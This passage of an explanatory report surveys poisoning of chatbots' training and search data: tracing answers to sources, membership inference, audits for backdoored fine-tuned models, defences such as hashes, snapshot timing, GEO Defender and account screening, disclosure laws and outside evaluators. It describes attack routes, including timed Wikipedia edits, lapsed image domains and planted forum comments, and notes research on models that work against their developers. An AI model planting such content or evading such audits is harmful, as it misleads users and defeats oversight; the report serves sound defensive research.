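This method doesn't work well on chatbots' training text. It relies on the attacker changing a picture after the dataset's release, so that the old and new versions differ. If a fake review was already on the page when the crawler arrived, there is no such difference to find, and an investigator would have to recognise the review as fake from its content or the account that posted it.

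### Tracing an answer to the training data

Another approach starts with a model's answer and works back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the output of the Allen Institute's open models with everything they trained on. For the largest model covered, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system finds runs of words in the answer that also occur in the training data, keeps the long ones made up of unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It can do this in about 4.5 seconds because the researchers sorted the corpus in advance, like the words in a dictionary. If one of these models claimed that a purifier had won a laboratory test, a user might find the page with those words and see who published it.

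Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer. A phrase such as "quiet enough for a bedroom" could match many honest reviews, and the model might have written it without having seen the planted one. Researchers can estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues say the classical method takes too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

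OLMoTrace can also miss the true source when the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source, because each new name broke up the matching text. A model can also reword a false claim about a purifier without changing its meaning, and a search for exact wording may then find nothing.

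OpenAI could build a tool like this for ChatGPT, since all it requires is the training data. Outsiders could not.

### Inferring what a model has read

An investigator who has found a planted page but lacks the training data can try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on that page, which researchers call membership inference. Most methods rely on models' tendency to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the investigator needs the probability of each token as well as the answer.

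Membership inference methods try to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. Researchers often score them by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random document from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that models train on most of their huge datasets only once or a few times. Another is that documents outside the training data often overlap with documents in it.

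A more recent comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 old and new methods on open models and got somewhat better results, but the best method still averaged only 0.68. A simple method from 2021 did as well as any. When the two groups of documents also differed in other ways, such as date or vocabulary, some scores changed by as much as 0.42. A method can therefore appear to detect training data when it is only distinguishing old text from new.

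Using much more computation hasn't solved the problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known methods, with 128 of them used for each attack. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It rose to 0.744 for a small model trained on every document twice.

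Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared an altered language model with the unaltered version, which no outsider could do with ChatGPT. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. The Allen Institute's released model had seen the same data in the same order apart from the swaps. The researchers chose each added document at random from a pair similar in length and difficulty.

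Even with the twin, they could seldom identify an individual document that the model had seen only once. The AUC was 0.767. When they set the test to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, it caught 3.8% of the seen ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and a separate threshold for each type of document raised it further, to 31.4%.

A 3.8% detection rate is even less useful when most suspicious text never reached the model. At Graf and colleagues' survival rates, only about 400 of every 10,000 planted comments would reach the training data. The test would correctly flag about 15 of these and wrongly flag about 96 of the other 9,600, so most of its flags would be wrong. Comments are also probably harder to detect than the documents in the experiment because they are short.

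The method works much better on a whole collection. With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the 5% significance level. The test also detected most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A seller who floods the web with copies of the same review may therefore leave a detectable trace, but one who posts a few well-placed comments probably won't.

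An outsider would still need a model close to the twin. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, requiring 14 pairs. Using only a published version from before the final stage raised the number to 87. Methods that used no second model did little better than guessing on documents of mixed types.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that none of these methods can prove what a commercial model trained on. A convincing test needs a known rate of false accusations. Measuring that rate requires models trained without the disputed text, and outsiders can't train another ChatGPT or find out what else was in its data. Testing the model on newer documents is no substitute, because they differ from the disputed text in ways besides being absent from the training data. Unpublished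 drafts of the same text don't solve the problem either, because once the final version is public, other people may quote or discuss it on pages the model trained on.

They describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. A model may reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. A publisher can also watermark its text before releasing it, or add a random identifier to each article. With an identifier, the test is whether the model finds the real one more probable than the alternatives:

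false-accusation rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of identifiers the publisher could have chosen and k is the lowest rank that counts as a match. With nine random digits, N is a billion. If the real identifier has to be among the 1,000 most probable, the risk of a false accusation is at most one in a million.

A forum could use this to prove that a company had trained a model on its threads, including any fake reviews in them. But the forum would have to add the identifiers before the crawler arrived, so the method can't help someone who finds old planted comments on a site that never used identifiers. It also can't show whether the comments changed the model's answers.

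### An audit that compares a model with its earlier self

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) presents an audit for poisoned fine-tuning data that needs neither the data nor the model's weights. The auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and must have a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted. The auditor also needs token probabilities, but those of the five most likely tokens at each position are enough.

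The audit looks for poisoning that has no trigger phrase but affects one kind of task. One poisoned model, for instance, tended to mention Guatemala when asked for a short verse. The audit gives the fine-tuned model and the base model the same prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where their next-word probabilities differ most. It then samples 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

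The researchers poisoned versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, with 10, 30 or 50 examples among 1,000 clean ones, then tested the audit on those models. They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 53 Llama models with successful attacks | Correct task reported for 45 |
| All 108 poisoned Llama models | Correct task reported for 56 |
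| All 108 poisoned Qwen models | Correct task reported for 61 |
| 30 clean models | 1 wrongly flagged |
| 108 poisoned Llama models, with the target task left off the list | 100 passed as clean |

The last row shows the most serious failure, because a real auditor would have to guess what an attacker might target. Testing every task on the list thoroughly doesn't solve this problem. When Sun and colleagues did so, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

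Ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. The audit wrongly flagged one clean model because the model had started writing "make sure" when summarising dialogues. In a smaller test, the researchers gave 12 poisoned models a wider range of clean training tasks. The audit then identified the right task for at most two models, down from eight, because the clean tasks had changed the models more than the poison had. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks raised the number back to eight, but the second stage then took over three times as much computation.

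The audit also misses content that the base model already produces. It missed two of the three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in short verses, because the base model often mentions birds in verses too. It could miss poisoning that promotes a well-known purifier brand for the same reason, since an unpoisoned model already recommends the brand sometimes. The audit would also miss a slight preference, because the planted words would never appear in 60% of answers. If the poison had been in the pretraining data, both models would have learned it, so comparing them might reveal nothing.

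Examining the models' internal states didn't help much. The two signals that compared these states ranked the target task in the top three for only 25 and 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for the audit's first stage. When the researchers added clean models fine-tuned on the same task, the target task ranked in the top three for all 108. An outside auditor is unlikely to have such clean models, and even in this test a high ranking didn't distinguish poisoning from ordinary training on the task.

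Sun and colleagues also tried a method for recovering triggers from Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), which has a model generate text under many settings and looks for recurring strings that might be triggers. It flagged two of four models that had real triggers, but none of 18 models whose poisoning depended on the task. Those 18 scored no higher than clean models. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of poisoning to expect would have to run several methods, and a clean result from all of them would rule out only the kinds of poisoning those methods can detect.

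### Following a citation

Retrieval poisoning is easier for an outsider to investigate than training-data poisoning when the chatbot links to the page it used. With an open-source research agent, a tester can block that page, ask the question again, and compare the answers. This is close to comparing models trained with and without the suspect data, which is hard for an outsider to do.

Establishing intent still takes separate investigation. Tang and colleagues traced citations to the Chinese GEO network, but they describe the network's share of those citations as a measure of "exposure, not intent".

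## What providers and platforms can do to keep poison out

A chatbot company can leave a suspicious page out of a training corpus or search results without proving that somebody planted it, and it loses little if the page was legitimate. It also has the training data, weights and search records that outsiders lack. But a rule that removes planted text from billions of pages will also remove legitimate text, and researchers have measured that loss for only a few of the defences they recommend.

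### Before training

Six image datasets now publish hashes of their pictures, which stop the lapsed-domain attack completely if the maintainers computed them before anyone tampered with the pictures. Carlini and colleagues added the hash check to a tool that made 75% of the download requests they observed, though only as an option. The check also rejects every harmless picture that a site has resized since the hashes were computed. Looser hashes would accept those pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match a loose hash.

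Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order, so that nobody could time a bad edit to the minute. Volunteers on English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia spread the copying over 24 hours, the share of articles safe from a badly timed edit would be

1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%.

It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Judging from past edits, volunteers undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. A day's delay would hardly matter for a model that takes months to train.

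Carlini and colleagues calculated both figures from edit histories, and nobody has tried either defence on a real snapshot. An attacker would do better than these figures by repeatedly restoring the edit from new accounts, or by choosing a neglected article or a language with few editors.

Neither method works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only material that appears on many different sites. That would stop a seller with one website, but it might help the Chinese GEO network, which promoted a single bicycle brand through 188 accounts.

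Graf and colleagues propose several defences for ordinary web pages but tested none of them. Extraction software could delete comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Deleting them all would close the route that HALFLIFE measured, if the software recognised every comment section. It would also remove useful comments from the training data, such as an owner's report that a purifier started rattling after six months.

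Developers could also give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. This is a milder measure, and a spammer can get around it by registering.

The remaining proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. Developers would often have an earlier copy, since about 77% of the pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl came from addresses already in the archive. But most new comments are presumably honest, so developers would still have to check the flagged pages for poison. The comparison would also miss anything posted before the first crawl.

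Site owners can block planted comments earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using moderation tools that detect repeated comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of pages with comments used WordPress, a publishing program, so changing its default settings might block more planted comments than thousands of site owners acting separately.

### During and after training

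Developers fine-tune their models on clean data anyway, and this can remove some poison without extra work. Fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in pretraining, but not Hu and colleagues' malicious command. Developers could write examples to undo a backdoor like that one, but they would have to find it first.

Sun and colleagues' tests showed that searching for an unknown backdoor can be unreliable. A developer with data it knows to be clean has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can train clean models for comparison, which helped considerably in those tests. Graf and colleagues warn that if the poison is in the pretraining data, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

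### While the chatbot searches

A company can change how its chatbot handles web pages without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested three types of defence against planted forum comments.

Blocking user-generated pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because many of the blocked pages were useful. When the researchers asked about Mexican restaurants in Austin, the agent's unpoisoned report cited praise for El Naranjo, a real restaurant, from a local food forum on Reddit. The researchers planted their invented restaurant in a search snippet from the same forum, so blocking the forum would remove the real recommendation along with the fake one.

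The other two defences looked for anomalies, either in the text the agent received or in the finished report. Neither reliably identified the poisoning. The team tested only lightweight detectors, and one that uses more computation might do better, but thirteen words of praise for a restaurant contain few signs of poisoning to detect.

After press coverage of the research, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that it was under attack and changed how they moderated it.

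GEO Defender, a defence from September 2026, did much better against a different problem. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) consider pages that somebody has rewritten to suit a model's preferences without adding anything false. Neither fact-checking nor a filter for hidden commands can catch such a page.

GEO Defender first changes the reranker, the program that sorts search results before the model reads them. The researchers kept an existing reranker fixed and trained a small add-on with pairs of pages. In some pairs, the original page had to outrank its rewritten version. In others, a different honest page had to outrank the rewritten one. For each page, the training tracks

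r = log(p_new ÷ p_old)

where p_old is the probability that the original reranker gives the page and p_new is the probability with the add-on. Training raises r for honest pages relative to rewritten ones. It also discourages the add-on from moving two honest pages by different amounts, which keeps the original judgment of relevance mostly intact.

Some rewritten pages still get through, so the chatbot also receives written advice on using its sources. Another model drafts this advice by comparing answers that an attack failed to influence with answers that it did influence or that left out information from honest pages. The method changes only the chatbot's instructions, so it works with commercial models whose weights the defender can't alter.

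Li and colleagues tested the defence with seven rewriting methods and five language models, two of them closed commercial ones. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%. The chatbots' use of honest evidence stayed at 94.12% of its previous level, and the quality of their answers hardly changed. The researchers needed only 36 examples to build the defence, and it also worked against rewriting methods that were not used to build it.

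These are the best results for any defence at this stage, but the test assumed that each attacker controls one page among the search results, while a GEO vendor can publish dozens. The test also doesn't cover cases like the fictitious wristband on Chinese television, which had no honest original page to restore to its place.

Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism with different intent, so honest publishers could be penalised unfairly. A charity that adds statistics and quotations to a page about air quality might drop in the rankings just as a purifier seller would. If the 6% loss of honest evidence also occurred on questions that nobody had attacked, it would affect far more answers than the attacks do.

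### Looking at accounts instead of articles

Tang and colleagues argue that no defence that examines articles one at a time will be enough. The Chinese GEO network's articles read like ordinary ones, and their titles changed after the television exposé. Checking an answer against its citations doesn't help when the citations are the planted pages.

The coordination between accounts persisted through these changes. The table shows three of its signs on Bilibili.

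| Sign | GEO network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an account's active weeks in which another account promoted the same client (median client) | 61.5% | 29.4% expected by chance |
| Time until another account posted about the same client (median) | 24.2 hours | 89.7 hours expected by chance |
| Followers (median account) | 9 | 913 for 11 genuine news outlets |

The first comparison is partly circular, because an account could qualify as part of the network by posting about a client at the same time as other accounts. The researchers repeated the test without the accounts that qualified only in this way, and 101 of 174 clients still showed more overlap than chance would explain.

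Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms screen accounts for signs such as promoting several unrelated clients, copying titles and publishing bursts of posts about one client. A platform could start with the busiest accounts, since the top 116, or 5.8% of the accounts, published 27.5% of the placements.

They add that chatbot companies should treat pages from a coordinated group as one source and consider the publishing account's history. A system that merged copies would have counted the two overlapping pages behind one of Wenxin's bicycle answers as one piece of evidence.

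The case for looking at accounts is persuasive, but nobody has tested it as a defence. The researchers' own rule also flagged most of the few ordinary accounts they checked, so a platform that used it to ban accounts could silence many honest writers. Vendors also discard accounts quickly. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% had published no placements in the last 60 days of the study, so a slow investigation would often ban accounts their owners had already abandoned.

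Vendors may also start hiding these signs once platforms act on them. They had little reason to stagger their posts or vary their titles while nobody penalised them for coordinating. Doing so would raise their costs, which might still help, since the trade depends on cheap articles.

### Google's spam policy

Google has the most prominent rule against manipulating AI answers. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google uses automated systems to look for violations, and its staff sometimes review a site and impose a penalty, called a manual action. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

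Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google also warned site owners about manipulating or buying citations for AI search. The warning doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which is not part of Google Search.

The penalties work better against sellers who own a website than against those who post on other people's. If a seller praises its purifier in a Reddit thread, demoting the thread also hides the honest comments around it. Google has a separate policy against publishing material on an established site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, but it exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech research to explain why Google will find the policy hard to enforce at the source.

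Google does seem to have become more active against spam. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counts four spam updates in 2026. One came in June, the month after Google clarified its policy, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*. In August, Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, described signs that the latest update had targeted mass-produced pages. By October some search specialists were noticing more manual actions, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*

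This is weak evidence that Google is enforcing the new wording, because mass-produced pages already broke its older rules and a site owner who loses traffic after an update usually has to guess why.

Lily Ray, who had told Germain how easily one article could change chatbots' answers, studied 100 searches for business software, focusing on companies that put themselves first in their own "best of" lists. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its publisher out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Ray also found that citations of these lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%.

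Rijo points out that Ray's consultancy work includes helping sites that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The 83% doesn't show that Google penalised anyone, since a model might discount self-praise without any policy. Because a list costs little to publish, a company might be satisfied with the other 17%.

### Is filtering mathematically impossible?

*On the Poisoning of LLMs* quotes Bjarnason as saying that, according to the AI researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi, such filtering is mathematically impossible. If that were true in general, most of the defences above would be pointless.

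Bjarnason was probably thinking of *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022). In it, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues make the narrower claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between how accurate a large model is and how strongly its developer can guarantee its security. Their mathematics comes from earlier theorems about a simpler problem, estimating an average when some of the people supplying the numbers are lying.

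Training a model is like estimating an average in that both combine contributions from many people. At each training step, every example pushes the weights in some direction, and the training program adds the pushes together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that training a secure model is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely. Their argument is plausible, but it is not a proof about language models.

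An invented example shows why such limits exist. Suppose 100 people vote on whether an air purifier is quiet, and up to ten votes may be fake. Ten vote "quiet" and 90 vote "noisy".

- If the seller planted the ten "quiet" votes, none of the 90 honest owners found the machine quiet.
- If a rival planted ten of the "noisy" votes, ten of the 90 honest owners found it quiet, or 11%.

The votes are identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only the votes must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of them. Collecting a million votes in the same proportions would not lower this minimum error.

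The argument depends on the developer learning from people it can't verify, some of whom are malicious. Honest people must also disagree, because otherwise the fakes would stand out. For example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that some people would name Roger Federer as the greatest tennis player of all time, and others Rafael Nadal. They also assume that the most accurate models have to be very large and memorise much of their training data.

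Size matters because it gives a fake contribution more room to hide. If one honest person supplies m examples to a model with d parameters, the average push from those examples typically differs from that person's true average by about

σ × √(d ÷ m)

where σ measures how much single examples vary in each parameter. With 10,000 examples and one parameter, the distance is 0.01σ. With a billion parameters it is about 316σ. Honest contributions to a large model are therefore scattered so widely that a malicious one may not look unusual.

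Even if all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to guarantees against every possible attack. A filter that removed nearly all the fake purifier reviews on the web would be very useful and would not contradict the result.

A provider that can choose and verify its sources also has more information than the filter in the example, which receives only votes. If it could check purchases well enough to be sure that at most one vote in 100 was fake, the unavoidable error with one "quiet" vote and 99 "noisy" ones would fall to about half a percentage point. Tracing text to its author can also reduce the share of malicious contributions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves describe the traceability of data sources as a widely accepted condition for security.

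They answer that too little verified text exists. They estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all the world's books about 10 trillion, only a fraction of them trustworthy. A billion internet users writing 300 words a day would produce about a quadrillion words in a decade, a hundred times as many as the books contain. Social media conversations made up 50% of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, compared with 13% for books and 4% for Wikipedia. They say that using only high-quality sources would greatly harm a model's performance.

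That claim about supply and cost is less clear-cut than the mathematics. The largest model covered by OLMoTrace was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, so by their own estimate fewer than half of the world's books would provide as much text. A developer would still need the rights to those books and some way to judge which ones to trust. Books also wouldn't help a shopper judge an air purifier that came out last month.

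## What providers disclose about their data and what the law requires

The public learns about a provider's data filters only from what the provider chooses or has to publish. On softwarecrisis.dev, Bjarnason complained in 2023 that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI refused to document their training data and denied impartial researchers the access needed to replicate studies. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, supports his complaint. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model on public and licensed data, but withheld how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

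Companies now publish more than that, but it is unclear whether any of it would help a reader discover a few hundred planted documents.

### What the companies publish

AI companies usually release a system card or model card with each new model, describing how they built and tested it. The table compares the cards for three models from 2025, all since superseded, with what the Allen Institute for AI has released about Olmo 3.

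| | Sources | Filtering | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | Public internet, data from partners, material from users, trainers and researchers | Filters for quality and personal information | Not described separately |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | Public internet, non-public data from third parties, contractors' work, users' data, data made in-house | Deduplication and classification | Not described separately |
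| Google (Gemini 2.5) | Public web pages, code, images, audio and video | Deduplication, safety and quality filters | Instructions with answers, people's preferences, examples of tool use |
| Allen Institute (Olmo 3) | The corpus itself | Each step, with the software and document counts | The datasets themselves |

The three companies each describe their data in a paragraph or two. They name no websites, give no figures for how much the filters remove, and mention no check for planted text. A reader could not use these descriptions to find even one planted document.

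Olmo's training data is public and searchable, but that does not mean anyone has checked it for poison, and a reader still has to know what to look for. If somebody had planted 250 documents among the 3.15 billion web documents in its final training mix, a random sample of a million documents would have about a 7.6% chance of containing even one of them. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 38 million documents, which would take 72 years to read at one a minute without a break. A reader who already suspected a particular purifier brand could search for its name and might find the planted reviews in seconds.

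### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score AI companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the December 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford University (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's.

Some of that fall may be due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies. Rankings among the six companies scored in every edition are a fairer comparison. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that OpenAI dropped from second in 2023 to sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* says OpenAI submitted its own report, so it can't attribute its ranking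 to researchers overlooking its disclosures. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves.

Training data was a weak point for most companies in all three editions. Stanford HAI's *transparency in ai is on the decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about it. Anthropic's second place therefore doesn't mean outsiders can inspect Claude's training data. The scores also date from just before California's disclosure law took effect, so they exclude what companies published to comply with it.

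### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

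Under the Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, companies name the large public datasets they used, describe their own crawlers, and state whether they trained on data from their users. For scraped websites, they have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A list of domains could expose some kinds of poisoning. If a propaganda network had published enough text on one site to put it in the top 10%, a reader could spot the name. The list would be much less useful against purifier reviews posted as comments, because those would be spread over ordinary sites, many of them too small to appear. Even if a travel blog were listed, a reader wouldn't know from the list what a stranger had written under one of its articles.

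If a summary names Common Crawl, an outsider can search that public archive for a planted page. But data curation removes most archived pages, and the template doesn't require providers to list the ones that remain.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish documentation about their training data and update it after substantial changes to a model. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published the required documentation.

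The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. Developers have to describe where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when they collected it, and whether they cleaned or modified it. They also have to disclose whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, but they don't have to list websites or documents.

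OpenAI's summary gives the amount of text only as trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.00004% of one trillion tokens, so the summary would be the same whether or not someone had planted them. A developer could also truthfully report that it had cleaned its data even if the cleaning had missed all 250 documents.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Lawyers expect enforcement to come through California's general law against unfair competition. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law at the end of December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

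Legislators wrote both laws mainly for people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal data. A list of domains can help a newspaper publisher find that out, but someone looking for planted text needs the documents themselves or permission to search them.

### Are chatbots like used cars?

Bjarnason argued that this secrecy should lower the price of OpenAI's products. He took the idea from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which used-car sellers know whether a car is defective and buyers do not.

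Suppose a chatbot subscription is worth $20 a month if the model is sound and $8 if somebody has poisoned it. If buyers can't tell which is which, and believe that a share q of models are sound, they will pay

price = q × $20 + (1 − q) × $8.

When q is one half, the price is $14. A provider whose careful vetting brings its costs to $16 then loses money and leaves the market. Buyers realise that the remaining models are more likely to be poisoned, so they offer less. If all the sound providers leave, the price falls to $8.

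Bjarnason's advice to treat OpenAI's products as defective amounts to offering $8 from the start. In Akerlof's market, the price falls that low only after the good sellers have left. If buyers have reason to think that 95% of models are sound, they should pay $19.40, and the careful provider can stay in business. Whether the advice is right therefore depends on how common poisoning is, which Bjarnason did not know.

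He also uses "defect" in two ways. At one point he writes that the defects are security vulnerabilities that all the models appear to have. If so, there is no hidden difference between good and bad models, and buyers can pay less for all of them. Akerlof's argument applies only if some models are sound and others are not, for instance because attackers have actually poisoned some of them.

Chatbot companies depend on people renewing their subscriptions, whereas used-car dealers may never see a customer again. Akerlof named brands and guarantees as ways for a market to overcome the problem. A chatbot that started producing gibberish would quickly damage its maker's reputation. Reputation works less well against a chatbot's slight preference for one purifier, because the buyer may never learn that another machine was better, and someone who ends up with a noisy one will probably blame its manufacturer.

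Investors have not priced AI companies as Bjarnason recommended. Stanford University describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the most valuable private companies in history. These valuations don't show that the companies' models are sound, since investors may not have considered poisoning or may think it would cost the companies little.

### When the seller doesn't know either

The main weakness of the comparison is that a car dealer knows which cars are bad, while OpenAI may not know whether anyone has poisoned ChatGPT. OpenAI has the data, but it would have to search billions of documents, just as a reader of Olmo's corpus would, though with better tools and more staff.

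Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes a harmless case of a developer being surprised by its own data. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios used in Anthropic's research on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to transcripts of that research in the pretraining data. Nobody had planted the transcripts to manipulate the model, and the made-up names were easy to recognise. A false but ordinary-sounding product review would have been much harder to notice.

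If neither providers nor buyers know which models are poisoned, a provider with a sound model doesn't know it is sound, so it has no special reason to leave the market. Buyers should still pay less because of the risk, but the lower price doesn't start the cycle that drives out good sellers.

But providers, unlike buyers, know how carefully they vet their data. A company that spends heavily on looking for planted text can't prove that it does, so it can't charge more than a rival that only claims to look. Both then have a reason to spend less. This version of the lemons argument seems stronger than Bjarnason's because it works even if nobody has yet poisoned a commercial model.

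A careful company could try to avoid this problem by disclosing its training data. In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the good ones will, and buyers can then take silence as a bad sign. But publishing training data is costly, so buyers can infer little from OpenAI's silence about whether its data is clean.

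### What secrecy protects

Curating data takes a lot of expensive experimentation, and a competitor could copy the results from a full description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a complete list of sources would make it easier for other copyright holders to sue. The risk of being sued is a poor argument that secrecy benefits the public.

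The best public-interest argument for secrecy is that disclosure could help attackers. Graf and colleagues note that developers of open datasets such as Olmo's, DCLM and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools. An attacker could use this information to choose better targets or to test text before posting it. Graf and colleagues also expect models in less widely used languages to be easier to poison, because planted text would make up a larger share of the online text in those languages. An open project in such a language might be vulnerable for both reasons.

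How much an attacker would gain is unclear, and Graf and colleagues leave the question to others. In their test, rewording comments with feedback from the public filters brought no significant improvement. Spammers can also use the public tools to prepare text for closed models, whose developers may filter their data in similar ways.

Disclosing sources is also less risky than disclosing filters. An attacker who knows the exact score a page needs to pass could use it in the next attack, but learning that a finished corpus contains a certain page is less useful, since the attacker can no longer change that copy. The link-based image datasets that Carlini and colleagues attacked are an exception, because their images can still change. A developer could therefore publish a searchable copy of an old text corpus and keep its current filters private, although its lawyers might object.

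Much of the evidence about training data comes from open projects. The HALFLIFE estimate, the discovery of a crawler-trap page in FineWeb, and Banaei and colleagues' near-twin of an Olmo model all relied on published data or software. Nobody can repeat these studies on ChatGPT. Secrecy therefore prevents research with a large and proven benefit, in exchange for protection against poisoning that may be quite small. Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it matters mostly to the companies.

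### Letting a few outsiders in

A company can also show its data to outside assessors under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in the autumn of 2026, after pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's examples of what they may not see are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Training data is not among these examples, so METR can probably examine at least some of it. But if "customer data" includes the conversations that Anthropic trains on, METR can't check those for planted ratings.

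OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors receive "training and evaluation data" and other resources, depending on what each assessment needs. The table shows how this applies to each group.

| Assessor | Access to training material | What it is assessing |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Broad internal access; training data not among the published examples of exclusions | Risks, incidents and safeguards |
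| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | "Relevant training data" and records of changes to training | Whether models work against their developers |
| METR, at OpenAI | Records of the model's behaviour during one large reinforcement-learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Transcripts from earlier training runs | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Not specified; it studies the models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

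Some outsiders may now look at training data, but none has announced a search for planted text. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as an evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The closest match is the work of Apollo Research, which will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the team's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Apollo might come across poisoned examples along the way, but a web page praising a bad purifier would be irrelevant to that question.

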